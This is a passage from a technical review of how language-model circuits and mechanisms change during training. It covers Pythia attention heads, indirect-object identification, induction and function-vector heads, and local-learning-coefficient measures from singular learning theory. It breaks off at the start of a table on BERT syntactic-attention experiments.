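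Hakimi and colleagues also report that the single-fact heads in the last intermediate checkpoint overlapped by only 0.2 with those in the finished model. They describe this as turnover just before the end of training, but the finished model had been trained on 2.7 trillion tokens, more than three times as many as that checkpoint. The changes between neighbouring checkpoints, usually 21 billion tokens apart, are better evidence of rapid turnover. Even between neighbouring checkpoints, though, a head whose contribution is close to the threshold can switch category without behaving very differently.

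MLP blocks looked much steadier, and all 32 contributed throughout. But each block contains thousands of neurons, so a block can keep its general role while its neurons change. Because the study included no ablations, it can't show which of the changing heads the answers depended on.

### Timing and position across runs

All of these results come from single training runs. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), Trott asked what it means for two models to share a mechanism. Their components might do the same job, form at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth or connect to other components in the same way, and models that match in one respect may differ in another. Trott compared the timing and depth of attention heads that attend to the preceding token, using nine Pythia training runs at each of four sizes from 14 to 410 million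 parameters.

These heads appeared at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, at every size. Their curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between runs of different sizes. Any two curves that start low, rise once and stay high will correlate strongly, so the narrow range of starting points, roughly steps 512 to 2,000, is better evidence of shared timing. Larger models started slightly earlier, an effect of size that Aoyama and colleagues did not find for induction heads.

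The heads' positions were less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, some runs formed them in layer 3 and others in layer 4. An explanation based on a particular head therefore can't be expected to hold even for a second run on the same data, but one based on a type of head is more likely to. Trott examined only where the heads attended, not what they contributed to predictions. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports a similar agreement in timing between Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M for heads that may help interpret ambiguous words.

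### Features that persist

Heads are not the only possible unit. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, tracked features, which are directions in a model's activations that seem to represent something specific. They used a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that analyses many checkpoints together. It approximates the model's activation on input $x$ at checkpoint $t$ as

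$$\hat{a}_t(x) = b_t + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_{i,t}$$

where $f_i(x)$ is how strongly feature $i$ responds to the input, $d_{i,t}$ is the feature's direction at that checkpoint and $b_t$ is a constant offset. All checkpoints share the same $f_i(x)$, but each has its own directions. If a feature doesn't exist at some checkpoint, training the crosscoder shrinks $d_{i,t}$ towards zero there, so the length of $d_{i,t}$ shows when the feature appears and how strong it is.

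In 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, some features were present in the randomly initialized network and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. In Pythia-160M, features' directions before that point were nearly at right angles to their directions after it, and later they rotated only slowly. Most features that formed during training lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints come from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that formed around step 1,000 and lasted that long survived almost to the last checkpoint.

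This suggests that many features of a finished model existed for most of its training. It is weaker evidence about how the model computes them. The crosscoder treats a feature as the same if it responds to the same inputs, so a model could start computing that response with different heads without changing the crosscoder's result.

The features appeared in the order researchers would expect from what they know about induction, but the induction features appeared later than expected. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the preceding token formed between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features formed mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. By step 10,000, the model had trained on about 21 billion tokens, and induction heads normally form long before that. Ge and colleagues looked at a single middle layer, and their induction features may correspond to specialized uses of a general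 ability that the heads had already provided.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used the same technique on grammar tests. Early features responded to particular tokens, while later ones responded to whole grammatical categories, such as nouns formed from verbs. This shift continued after accuracy had levelled off, so stable accuracy doesn't mean the model's representations have stopped changing.

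### When Pythia prefers the wrong name

The step scores for IOI began only after the circuit had formed. Dahiya and Blondin found that earlier in training, Pythia models go through a period in which they prefer the repeated name. Accuracy here is the share of sentences in which the correct name has the higher logit of the two, so guessing would give 50%. In Pythia-160M, accuracy fell to 31.7% at step 2,000, a low point Dahiya and Blondin call the floor, and then rose to almost 100%. A model that hadn't learned the task would stay near 50%, so a score this low means something was pushing it towards the wrong name.

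The model was still improving in general, as its loss on ordinary text fell steadily from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. When its performance on the task was lowest, it gave the wrong, repeated name a probability of only 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%, and its top prediction was neither name on almost 99% of the prompts.

Dahiya and Blondin found the dip in all nine additional runs of Pythia-160M they tested, which differed in random seed, data order or initial parameters. The lowest accuracy in each run ranged from 14.7% to 36.3% and averaged 27.7%. The dip also appeared with new names, new sentence templates and two-token names. It is therefore a regular stage in how these models learn the task, at least at this size.

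To find out where the wrong preference came from, Dahiya and Blondin disrupted the second mention of the repeated name with the same patch as before. This patch lowers the finished model's logit difference by 4.12, but at the checkpoint where the average logit difference was lowest, it raised the average by 0.95, from −0.75 to 0.20. Random vectors again raised it almost as much. At the other three positions they tested, the effect kept the same sign throughout training.

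They also looked for attention heads that worsened the answer at the floor. They chose the heads using one set of prompts and tested them on another, with different names and templates, by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with no repeated names. This improved the logit difference in all three main models.

A head could raise the repeated name's logit without copying that name. To test for copying, Dahiya and Blondin changed only the information that these heads read from the first mention of the repeated name, substituting the other name. The heads' output shifted towards the substituted name, which is strong evidence that they copy whatever name they read. These heads may include some of the name movers described by Tigges and colleagues, since the floor in Pythia-160M comes at about 4 billion tokens, when name movers were forming.

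The early model does not yet suppress the repeated name. In the finished Pythia-160M, the most important suppressing head is head 9 in layer 8, which gives 93% of its attention to the second mention of the repeated name and strongly lowers that name's logit. When accuracy was at its lowest, the head gave that position less than 1% of its attention and had almost no direct effect on the logit. By the next checkpoint, 1,000 steps later, its attention to that position had risen to 85% and accuracy was recovering.

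Dahiya and Blondin then copied this head's final parameters into the early model and left everything else unchanged. They did the same with the corresponding head in two larger models:

| Model | Accuracy at the floor | Change in logit difference after replacing the copying heads' output | Accuracy with the mature suppressing head | Share of the eventual improvement recovered by that head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
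| Pythia-160M | 31.7% | +0.80 | 68.7% | 35.3% |
| Pythia-410M | 29.3% | +0.29 | 89.3% | 67.9% |
| Pythia-1B | 36.3% | +0.38 | 81.0% | 40.5% |

The last column compares logit differences. In Pythia-160M, for instance, the transplant raised the average from −0.75 to 0.85, closing 35.3% of the gap to the finished model's 3.79. The transplanted head operated on the early model's own activations, so those activations must already have contained the information it needed in a usable form.

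This also suggests why the effect of disrupting the second mention reversed. Once the suppressing head reads from that position, disrupting it removes the signal that identifies the name to suppress. At the floor, hardly anything useful used that signal, so the disruption mainly removed whatever pushed the model towards the wrong name.

Similar reversals appeared elsewhere. In two GPT-2 models from separate training runs, interfering with early information about repetition helped performance at step 1,500 but harmed it by the end, although the two models developed different suppressing heads. In OLMo-1B, the early benefit was only 0.04, compared with a later harm of 5.14. On the year-completion task, disrupting the starting year helped at step 1,000 and harmed later in all three main Pythia models. Pythia-410M already performed above chance on that task at step 1,000, so a component's effect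 can reverse without a dip in accuracy to signal it.

These results don't contradict the stable algorithm that Tigges and colleagues found at later checkpoints, but they show that the checkpoints the group left out as not meaningful had their own structure. Dahiya and Blondin can't say why copying develops before suppression. Suppression may be useful only once there is a copied name to suppress, or the order may come from the data. Telling these explanations apart would require changing the training.

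### Heads that change their function

Induction heads raise a similar problem, because some of them change function during training. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector (FV) heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. An FV head carries a compact representation of the task that a prompt demonstrates, such as translating a word. Inserting this representation into a prompt without demonstrations can make the model perform the task.

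To find such heads, Yin and Steinhardt gave the models prompts with ten demonstrations whose answers they had shuffled. They replaced one head's output with its average over correct prompts for the same task and measured how much the right answer gained:

$$S_{\text{FV}} = P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{head's output replaced}) - P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{head left alone})$$

The top 2% of heads by FV score and the top 2% by induction score did not overlap at all in seven models, and overlapped by only 5% to 15% in the rest. But FV heads typically had higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads, so ablating induction heads could easily also remove some of the FV mechanism. To separate the two, Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads while sparing the top FV heads, and ablated FV heads while sparing the top induction heads.

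In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads while sparing the top FV heads reduced accuracy on new tasks about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating FV heads still reduced it substantially. This is a serious objection to the idea that induction heads drive this kind of learning in large models. But the method also spares any top FV head that scores highly as an induction head, and such a head might contribute partly through induction.

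Yin and Steinhardt's finding is less of an objection to what Olsson and colleagues measured. Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score compares the loss on early and late tokens of ordinary text, while Yin and Steinhardt mainly tested whether a model could pick up a task from ten demonstrations. Researchers had called both abilities in-context learning, but they depend on different heads. When Yin and Steinhardt repeated their ablations with the loss-based score, induction heads mattered more than FV heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed with size.

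Changes across checkpoints may explain why the two scores are correlated. Many FV heads began as induction heads, and their induction scores fell as their FV scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps a model learn the more complex FV mechanism, which then replaces it. The one-way pattern fits this explanation, but it would also appear if both functions were easiest to learn in the same heads and induction developed faster. A stronger test would be to prevent induction heads from forming and check whether FV heads still appear.

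### Algorithms that replace one another

Smaller models show more clearly that training can replace one way of solving a task with another. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) reports experiments in which a transformer could label an item either by finding a matching example in its context (in-context learning) or by recalling the label from its parameters (in-weights learning). In-context learning appeared first, peaked and then faded as in-weights learning replaced it. The training loss kept falling throughout, and the change occurred even when the context always contained enough information to give the answer. An earlier study with the same set-up had stopped training after 500,000 steps, before the peak, so in-context learning had looked permanent.

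In-context learning does not always decline during training. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) argues that it fades when it ends up less accurate than recall. In one synthetic task where every context was relevant, in-context learning survived millions of training steps. In another experiment, where only half the examples in the context were relevant, it declined but did not disappear.

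*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes in-context learning as both competing and cooperating with the strategy that eventually replaces it, context-constrained in-weights learning. When the example in the context was made to match the item to be labelled, the replacement strategy lost its long-term advantage and in-context learning persisted. This is evidence that the data determine which strategy lasts, although a language model processing ordinary text has far more than two strategies available.

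Changing the training objective might have a similar effect in a large model. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) studied two 7-billion-parameter models that developers had retrained to fill in masked words in any order instead of always predicting the next one. It compared the 1,000 most important connections before and after retraining. On an arithmetic puzzle that requires planning ahead, only 1% to 3% of the combined connections appeared in both sets, and the important components moved from around layer 17 to around layer 5.

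On IOI the computation stayed at roughly the same depth, and Kong and colleagues conclude that the models largely preserved the pathways they needed for tasks of this type. But the overlap in connections was only 9% to 19%, so the evidence for preservation is weak. The large shift on the puzzle is also a change of location. It makes a new algorithm plausible but does not establish one, because a model could carry out the same steps in earlier layers.

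### What each kind of change counts against

These studies describe three kinds of change, and each is a problem for a different claim:

| What changes | Example | Claim that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The component | A name mover in Pythia-160M stops moving names and the model still performs IOI | These particular heads do the job throughout training |
| The algorithm | Recall from parameters replaces in-context learning in a small transformer | The mechanism that first produced the behaviour still produces it |
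| The component's effect | Disrupting the second mention of a name first helps IOI and later harms it | This component helps with the task whatever the rest of the model does |

When a circuit's components change during training, an explanation of one checkpoint can still be correct, but it may not apply to others. If a researcher has shown which heads perform IOI in the finished Pythia-160M, that finding is valid even if another head did part of the task at 20 billion tokens. But the researcher can't assume that the same heads will matter after further training.

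A well-tested account of the finished model also still holds if the algorithm changed during training, but a poorly tested account can lose support. For example, evidence that a mechanism and a behaviour appeared together may apply only to the period before the change. The old algorithm may also partly survive, as in-context learning did in one of the small transformers, and an account that mentions only the new algorithm would then be incomplete. Researchers can check for this by testing the finished model on inputs where the two algorithms give different answers.

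A reversal in a component's effect during training counts against a static explanation only if the explanation treats the component as inherently helpful or harmful. In the finished Pythia-160M, the state at the second mention supports the right answer. It would be wrong to infer that this state is inherently helpful, or that removing it would have hurt the model at every stage of training.

The reversal also suggests that, in the finished model, the early copying heads still favor the wrong name and a single suppressing head counteracts them. If so, disabling that head should bring the early failure back. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced its output with an average, the logit difference fell by 2.66, but accuracy remained at 78%, far above the early low of 31.7%. Other parts of the model must also have changed or be able to compensate, which the checkpoints alone had not shown.

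## Measuring the shape of the loss around a model as it trains

Researchers who follow a circuit across checkpoints have to decide beforehand what to measure, such as a type of attention head or the steps of a proposed algorithm, so they can miss changes that their measures don't cover. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian statistics, offers a measure that doesn't require this choice. The measure depends only on how the loss responds when the parameters move slightly.

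### Many settings, one function

There are usually many ways to change a network's parameters without changing its output. For instance, an attention head multiplies its input by $W_V$ and then by $W_O$, so doubling every entry of one matrix and halving every entry of the other leaves the head's output the same. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to measure this freedom in a trained network.

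Suppose training has reached parameters $w^*$ at a local minimum of the loss. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is less than $\epsilon$ above the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, this volume follows the law

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a whole number, equal to 1 in the examples below. The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). It is roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters each time the permitted error halves.

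Two parameters, $u$ and $v$, are enough to show how this works:

| Loss near the minimum | Settings with loss below $\epsilon$ | LLC | Reduction in area when $\epsilon$ falls 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u^2+v^2$ | A disc of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, with area $\pi\epsilon$ | 1 | 10,000-fold |
| $(u+v)^2$ | A strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ | 1/2 | 100-fold |
| $u^2+v^4$ | An oval about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ by $\epsilon^{1/4}$ | 3/4 | 1,000-fold |

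In the middle row, raising $u$ and lowering $v$ by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the data constrain only one direction. In the last row, the loss rises so slowly along $v$ that this direction adds 1/4 to the LLC instead of 1/2. A direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. If the loss rose quadratically and independently in each of a model's $d$ parameters, the LLC would be $d/2$, so a lower value means the data constrain the parameters less. Researchers therefore read the LLC as a measure of effective complexity.

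Steepness does not affect the exponent. The loss $100u^2+v^2$ confines the parameters to an ellipse with a tenth of the disc's area, but that area also shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon$, so the LLC is still 1.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can measure such a volume directly in millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead draw parameter settings near $w^*$ at random, favouring those with low loss:

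$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-n\beta L(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $\beta$ controls how strongly the draws favour low loss, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly they stay close to $w^*$. The estimate is the average rise in loss over the draws, multiplied by $n\beta$:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\right)$$

The one-parameter cases show why this works. If the loss rises as $u^2$ and $\gamma$ is negligible, the draws follow a bell curve and the average of $n\beta u^2$ is 1/2. If the loss instead rises as $u^4$, the average of $n\beta u^4$ is 1/4. Multiplying either loss by a constant greater than 1 narrows the draws by just enough to leave the average of $n\beta$ times the loss unchanged.

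Researchers usually produce the draws with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). They start from the trained parameters $w^*$ and repeatedly take a small gradient step, add random noise and pull the parameters back towards $w^*$. Lau and colleagues found the estimator accurate for networks with purely linear layers and up to 100 million parameters, for which the correct value is known from theory.

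The LLC is harder to estimate for transformer checkpoints. As Barez and colleagues note, its definition assumes that training has converged to a local minimum, but the loss is usually still falling at a checkpoint from the middle of training. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that researchers must also choose how large a neighbourhood to examine. No one knows the true LLC of a transformer, so researchers cannot check their estimates against it.

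### Why learning might proceed in stages

Singular learning theory also predicts when a Bayesian learner should change from one solution to another. Such a learner spreads its belief over all parameter settings and updates it as examples arrive. The region around a solution receives more belief if its free energy is lower, and for large $n$ this is approximately

$$F \approx nL + \lambda\log n$$

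Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 20, and another has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 30. With 1,000 examples, their free energies are about 638 and 697, so the learner's belief concentrates on the simpler solution. As the number of examples increases, the loss term grows faster than the complexity term, and beyond about 9,100 examples the more accurate solution has the lower free energy. In singular learning theory, a phase transition is this kind of switch in where the belief is concentrated, so a rapid change in a model doesn't necessarily count as one. When two solutions have equal loss, the belief concentrates on the one with the lower LLC, a principle that *Patterning* (2026) calls internal model selection.

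Gradient descent instead moves a single set of parameters step by step, without comparing the volumes of distant regions. The number of training steps also differs from the number of examples in the formula. Still, there is some evidence that the two processes behave alike. When Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with higher learning rates or smaller batches, it reached a lower LLC and better test accuracy, even though training loss was almost zero in most runs. This suggests that gradient descent can also favour simpler solutions, but it doesn't show that free energy determines when a transformer learns something new.

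The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes the loss around a checkpoint, regardless of how training reached it. Researchers need the Bayesian analogy only to explain why the LLC should change in stages.

### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC throughout the training of a language model with 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads. They marked a boundary wherever the curve briefly levelled off, which gave five stages. They then looked for changes in the model during each one:

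| Steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | To predict the next token from the current one alone |
| 900 to 6,500 | To use position and complete common phrases of three or four tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| 17,000 to the end | No significant change found |

The previous-token heads began to form before the induction heads. Muşat and colleagues derived the opposite order for their minimal model, but it doesn't seem to carry over to ordinary text.

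The second model had about 50,000 parameters. It had to predict the output for a new input from example pairs of inputs and outputs that followed a hidden linear rule. It first learned to make the best prediction possible without the examples, and then learned to use them. In the next two stages its LLC fell sharply while many weights in its final layers shrank to zero. It kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones.

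These results are encouraging because the boundaries came from the LLC alone, without using information about induction heads, and other training runs gave similar stages. But Hoogland and colleagues chose the other measures with these models in mind, so some of the matches may be coincidences. The last stage in each model had no match.

The LLC can also miss early signs of a mechanism. Heads that would later form the induction circuit began to share information during the second stage, before this was visible in their attention patterns or the model's outputs. Hoogland and colleagues detected the change with a measure designed for induction circuits, but the LLC curve had no separate boundary at that point. Falls in the LLC also remain unexplained. The usual theoretical examples involve a learner moving to a more complex solution, although moving to a simpler solution with the same loss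 would also lower the free energy.

### One head at a time

The LLC of a whole model cannot show which part is changing. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates the LLC of each of the language model's 16 attention heads separately, holding all other parameters fixed.

The heads' curves were similar at first and then diverged. An algorithm sorted the curves by shape into groups that matched the types researchers had assigned from the heads' behaviour, such as induction heads and previous-token heads. The remaining heads mostly memorized multigrams, sets of tokens that often occur together but not always side by side. In the second layer, heads with a higher LLC tended to have memorized more multigrams. Heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction, had lower LLCs. This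 fits the interpretation of the LLC as the amount of information a head holds.

The two induction heads had almost the same LLC when it was measured on ordinary text, but one had a much higher LLC on computer code. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues predicted that this head would specialize in patterns common in code. To check, they ablated each head and looked at which predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher LLC on code, these more often involved punctuation and repeated syntax, as predicted, though the check relied on inspecting selected examples.

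The method also led them to a circuit that nobody had described. They reasoned as follows:

1. A one-layer transformer can learn only simple multigrams, so text generated by such a model contains few complex ones.
2. From around step 6,500, the LLC of heads in the first layer of the two-layer model fell on this generated text compared with ordinary text. These heads seemed to be losing simple multigrams.
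3. Ablation showed that they still helped to predict multigrams, so they might have begun to pass information to heads in the second layer.
4. If so, cutting that connection should harm predictions that need both layers, such as closing nested brackets.

Path patching supported the last step. One second-layer head specialized in closing brackets. Replacing its input from the first-layer multigram heads with an average raised the loss on nested brackets, starting at about the time the LLC had indicated. By the end of training, the same replacement had little effect on non-nested brackets.

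This is the best example of geometry contributing to a mechanistic explanation. The LLC suggested which heads to examine and when they had changed, but path patching provided the evidence that information passed between the two layers.

### Susceptibilities

A head's LLC is an average over many predictions, so it does not show which ones the head helps with. Susceptibilities provide that detail. Researchers perturb the weights of one component $C$ many times, and record how much the average loss $L$ rises and how much the loss on a particular token $y$ in context $x$ changes. The susceptibility is

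$$\chi^{C}_{xy} = -\operatorname{Cov}\left(\Delta L_C,\; \ell_{xy} - L\right)$$

where $\Delta L_C$ is the rise in average loss from perturbing $C$ alone, and $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that token. If the perturbations that do the most general damage also do extra damage to this prediction, the susceptibility is negative, which suggests that the component supports the prediction. A positive value suggests that the component works against it. *Patterning* uses the same quantity to relate a model's structure to its training data.

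In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) calculated 16 susceptibilities for each token in its context, one for each head in the same two-layer model. They then used a program called UMAP to place tokens with similar susceptibilities close together on a map. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, when the induction heads were forming, tokens that completed a repeated phrase separated from the rest.

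Wang, Baker and colleagues also found an unexpected cluster of spaces that followed other spaces, roughly ordered by how many came before. They named it the "spacing fin" and suggested that the model learns to count spaces, perhaps using many heads together. The map looked similar in four training runs, although the runs used different heads for functions such as induction, so the fin is unlikely to be an accident of one run. They don't yet know how the model would do the counting. The tokenizer may also have made spaces unusually important, because it often treats them as separate tokens.

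By the end of training, a single direction accounted for 95% of the variation in susceptibilities. Heads throughout the model supported tokens at one end of this direction and opposed tokens at the other. The remaining 5% contains the details that distinguish one head from another, including the induction circuit. Any comparison between geometry and circuits has to separate a component's own changes from model-wide patterns like this one.

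### A comparison with a circuit in Pythia-1B

The two-layer language model is tiny, and researchers already knew much about its circuits when they measured its geometry. Ji, Wang and Sun ran a more demanding test in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026). They identified a circuit in Pythia-1B using interventions alone, then compared it with geometric measurements of all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints.

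The task was to close nested brackets of four types. For example, after "( [ ]" the next closing bracket should be ")". Pythia-1B gave the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which were usually legal too. When Ji and colleagues compared only the four closing brackets, the model ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

They ablated each component and then restored components to a damaged model until it recovered most of its performance. With further tests, they identified 26 components that together encode each bracket, update a record of which brackets are open, read the needed type from it and produce the answer. To check this account, they removed the 24 directions in the components' outputs that seemed to hold the record of open brackets, and accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random directions instead left accuracy at 58% to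 63%.

To study the geometry, Ji and colleagues measured how far the model's predictions moved from their original values when they changed a component's weights. A checkpoint always matches its own predictions, so it is an exact minimum of this measure even if training has not converged. This avoids one of the main objections to estimating the local learning coefficient (LLC) during training.

At the final checkpoint, the rank correlation between a component's estimated LLC and the effect of ablating it was 0.64, where 1 means both measures rank the components in the same order. On brackets from natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16. Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit on natural text and had only 177 positions to score there, compared with 5,493 in the artificial strings. Even so, a researcher who used the estimated LLC to find important components in natural text would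 often have picked the wrong ones.

Both correlations also depend on how the researchers scale their perturbations. In the main analysis, Ji and colleagues perturbed each weight in proportion to the typical size of the weights in its matrix. When they used perturbations of the same absolute size for every weight, the correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56. Lau and colleagues proved that the exact LLC doesn't depend on such choices, but practical estimates of it do.

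### Complexity or curvature

The estimates differ from the exact LLC in another way. If the loss is quadratic, each direction contributes

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{s\mu}{1+s\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the curvature in that direction and $s$ combines the size of the perturbations with how strongly the draws favour low loss. When $s\mu$ is large, the contribution is close to 1/2, so the estimate counts constrained directions as the theory intends. When $s\mu$ is small, the contribution is about $s\mu/2$, so the estimate adds up curvature instead.

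Ji and colleagues' LLC estimates at the final checkpoint mostly reflected curvature. They ranked components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did, with a correlation of 0.997. The Fisher trace is the total curvature of the loss over all of a component's directions, and researchers used it to judge the importance of parameters long before anyone applied the LLC to language models. The correlation of 0.64 between the estimates and the effects of ablation is therefore better evidence for a link between curvature and ablation than for anything specific to singular learning theory.

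We would not expect even an exact LLC to rank components by importance. Ji and colleagues give the example of a parameter that equals 1 and is multiplied by a fixed number to produce the output. The parameter's LLC is 1/2 regardless of the fixed number, but setting the parameter to zero does more damage when that number is larger.

### Changes during training

If a circuit's geometry tracks its formation, a component's curvature should change when its causal effect does. Ji and colleagues measured how the Fisher trace and the effect of ablation changed between neighbouring checkpoints, then correlated the two changes, adjusting for the model's overall loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The median correlation across the 144 components was 0.51, and 97% of the components had a positive correlation.

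When Ji and colleagues replaced each component's own ablation effects with the median over the whole model, the correlation was still 0.50, so most of this agreement did not come from the individual components. The correlation was also only slightly higher for the circuit's 26 components (0.56) than for the others (0.49). The Fisher trace evidently shows when components in general are becoming more or less influential, but it is of little use for identifying which ones are joining the circuit.

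Two other measures were more specific to each component. One is the curvature of the loss when a component's whole output is slightly strengthened or weakened. Changes in this curvature had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the component's own ablation effect, and only 0.12 with the model-wide median. But setting a component's output to zero is the extreme case of weakening it, so this measure is close to a small-scale ablation. It can help check that a result doesn't depend on removing the component completely, but it isn't independent evidence that the component matters.

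The other measure used a much larger $s$, which made the estimate behave more like a count of constrained directions. Its correlation was 0.40 with a component's own effect and 0.13 with the model-wide median. Among the 26 circuit components, its correlation with their own effects was only 0.09. Ji and colleagues suggest that these components gain influence along directions that the data already constrain, which increases the curvature but not the count.

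### A redundant group of heads

At step 32,000, ablating the eight first-layer heads together reduced the model's preference for the correct closing bracket by 2.80 logits, while the effects of ablating them one at a time added up to only 0.08 logits. Changes in the sum of the heads' Fisher traces correlated at 0.71 with changes in the sum of their individual effects, but at only 0.03 with changes in their joint effect.

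The two correlations use different measures of damage, which exaggerates that contrast. When both use the preference for the right bracket, they are 0.22 and 0.03, and their margins of error overlap. But neither suggests that adding up the geometry of single heads reveals what the group does.

Suppose a model's output is $a+b-ab$, with $a$ and $b$ both equal to 1. Changing either parameter alone leaves the output at 1, so each has an LLC of 0 by itself, and ablating either one has no effect. Setting both to zero changes the output to 0. Measuring the geometry of one part at a time can therefore miss parts that compensate for each other, just as ablating one part at a time did with the backup name movers in GPT-2 Small. Researchers can vary all of these parts together, but then they need to know which ones to include.

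### How far the samples move

Ji and colleagues also found that the standard sampler, SGLD with the usual settings, did not stay near the trained model. They ran it on five components and on the full model, at four checkpoints. By the end, it had typically moved each weight by about three times the typical size of the weights in its matrix. No run stayed within the limits the researchers had set for preserving the model's predictions.

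When the sampler was set to favour low loss more strongly, it began to train the model on the small set of test strings, and the loss fell below its starting value. The estimated LLC was then negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases, which is impossible for a true LLC. To keep the predictions intact, the pull towards the original weights had to be set to about 7,000 times its usual value. At that strength the loss hardly affected the draws, so they contained almost no information about the model. Ji and colleagues concluded that researchers should fix the permitted region explicitly instead of trying to tune the sampler to stay inside it.

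This is a serious problem for LLC estimates in large models, but it doesn't directly refute the work on the two-layer transformers, which Ji and colleagues did not test. Hoogland and colleagues tuned the sampler for those models and checked for runs that escaped to better solutions. Estimates from a sampler that wanders away from the trained model can also reflect a real change in the model. In Pythia-1B, they rose along with the model's ability to represent the distance to the last unmatched bracket, with a correlation of 0.46 after the same adjustments, higher than for any strictly local measure. But for changes between neighbouring checkpoints the correlation was only 0.02, so the estimates could not show when that ability formed.

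### Evidence for a circuit, or a reason to look for one

Measuring the LLC doesn't require assuming a mechanism, so the result could disagree with a proposed circuit. But it supports one explanation over another only if its value would differ depending on which is right. A high LLC means that the data constrain many of a head's parameters, which could be true whether the head copies names or detects repetition. The Clock and Pizza algorithms for modular addition might produce different LLCs, but no one could tell which value belonged to which algorithm without a theory that predicted them. Ablating a component is a more direct way to test whether it matters.

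On present evidence, the geometry of the loss mainly helps researchers decide when in training to look for a new mechanism, and in small models it sometimes helps them decide where. It could provide stronger evidence for an explanation if the explanation predicted a particular change in the LLC before anyone measured it. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues came close to this. They reasoned that induction heads should have a higher LLC on code, where repetition is common, and that heads specialized in phrases rare in code should have a lower one. Both predictions held, but they followed from the heads' general types and did not test how the heads worked. It is also unknown whether a change in geometry helps cause a new mechanism or only accompanies it, a question Hoogland and colleagues leave to future work.

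## Experiments that block or force a mechanism during training

Attention scores, ablation effects and curvature can all change together as a network learns, so watching them can't show which change caused the others. To find out, researchers can interfere with training by blocking a mechanism, supplying it ready-made or removing the reason to learn it, and then check whether the behaviour still develops.

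Blocking a mechanism from the start of training tests whether training can produce the behaviour without it, since the network has the whole of training to develop another solution. Ablating the mechanism in a finished network doesn't test this, because the rest of the network has already adapted to it. Suppose one component adds 5 to a logit and a later one has learned to subtract 5. The two cancel out, but ablating the first leaves the −5 behind, and the network starts making mistakes. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, suggest that this could happen with structures that a network needed only early in training.

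### Attention between related words

Chen and colleagues studied BERT, a transformer that fills in masked words using the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads specialize in grammatical relations. For example, when BERT predicts "nests" in "builds ugly nests", one head may attend to the adjective and another to the verb. Earlier studies of fully trained models had found that such heads identify these relations well, and that removing them does more damage than removing other heads.

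In ordinary training, this syntactic attention rose abruptly during a steep drop in the loss, between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Soon after, the model improved sharply at choosing the grammatical sentence from pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". This order suggests the attention pattern supports grammar, but among 25 BERT models trained from different seeds, those with more syntactic attention did no better on the grammar test.

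To test the connection directly, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{BERT}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

The sum covers pairs of grammatically related words, and $\gamma$ is the largest share of attention that any head gives from one word to the other, added over both directions. A positive $\lambda$ penalizes syntactic attention and a negative one rewards it. The results are averages over three models per setting, and the loss leaves out the added term:

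| Syntactic attention | Loss at 100,000 steps | Grammar accuracy | Loss at 300,000 steps | Grammar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
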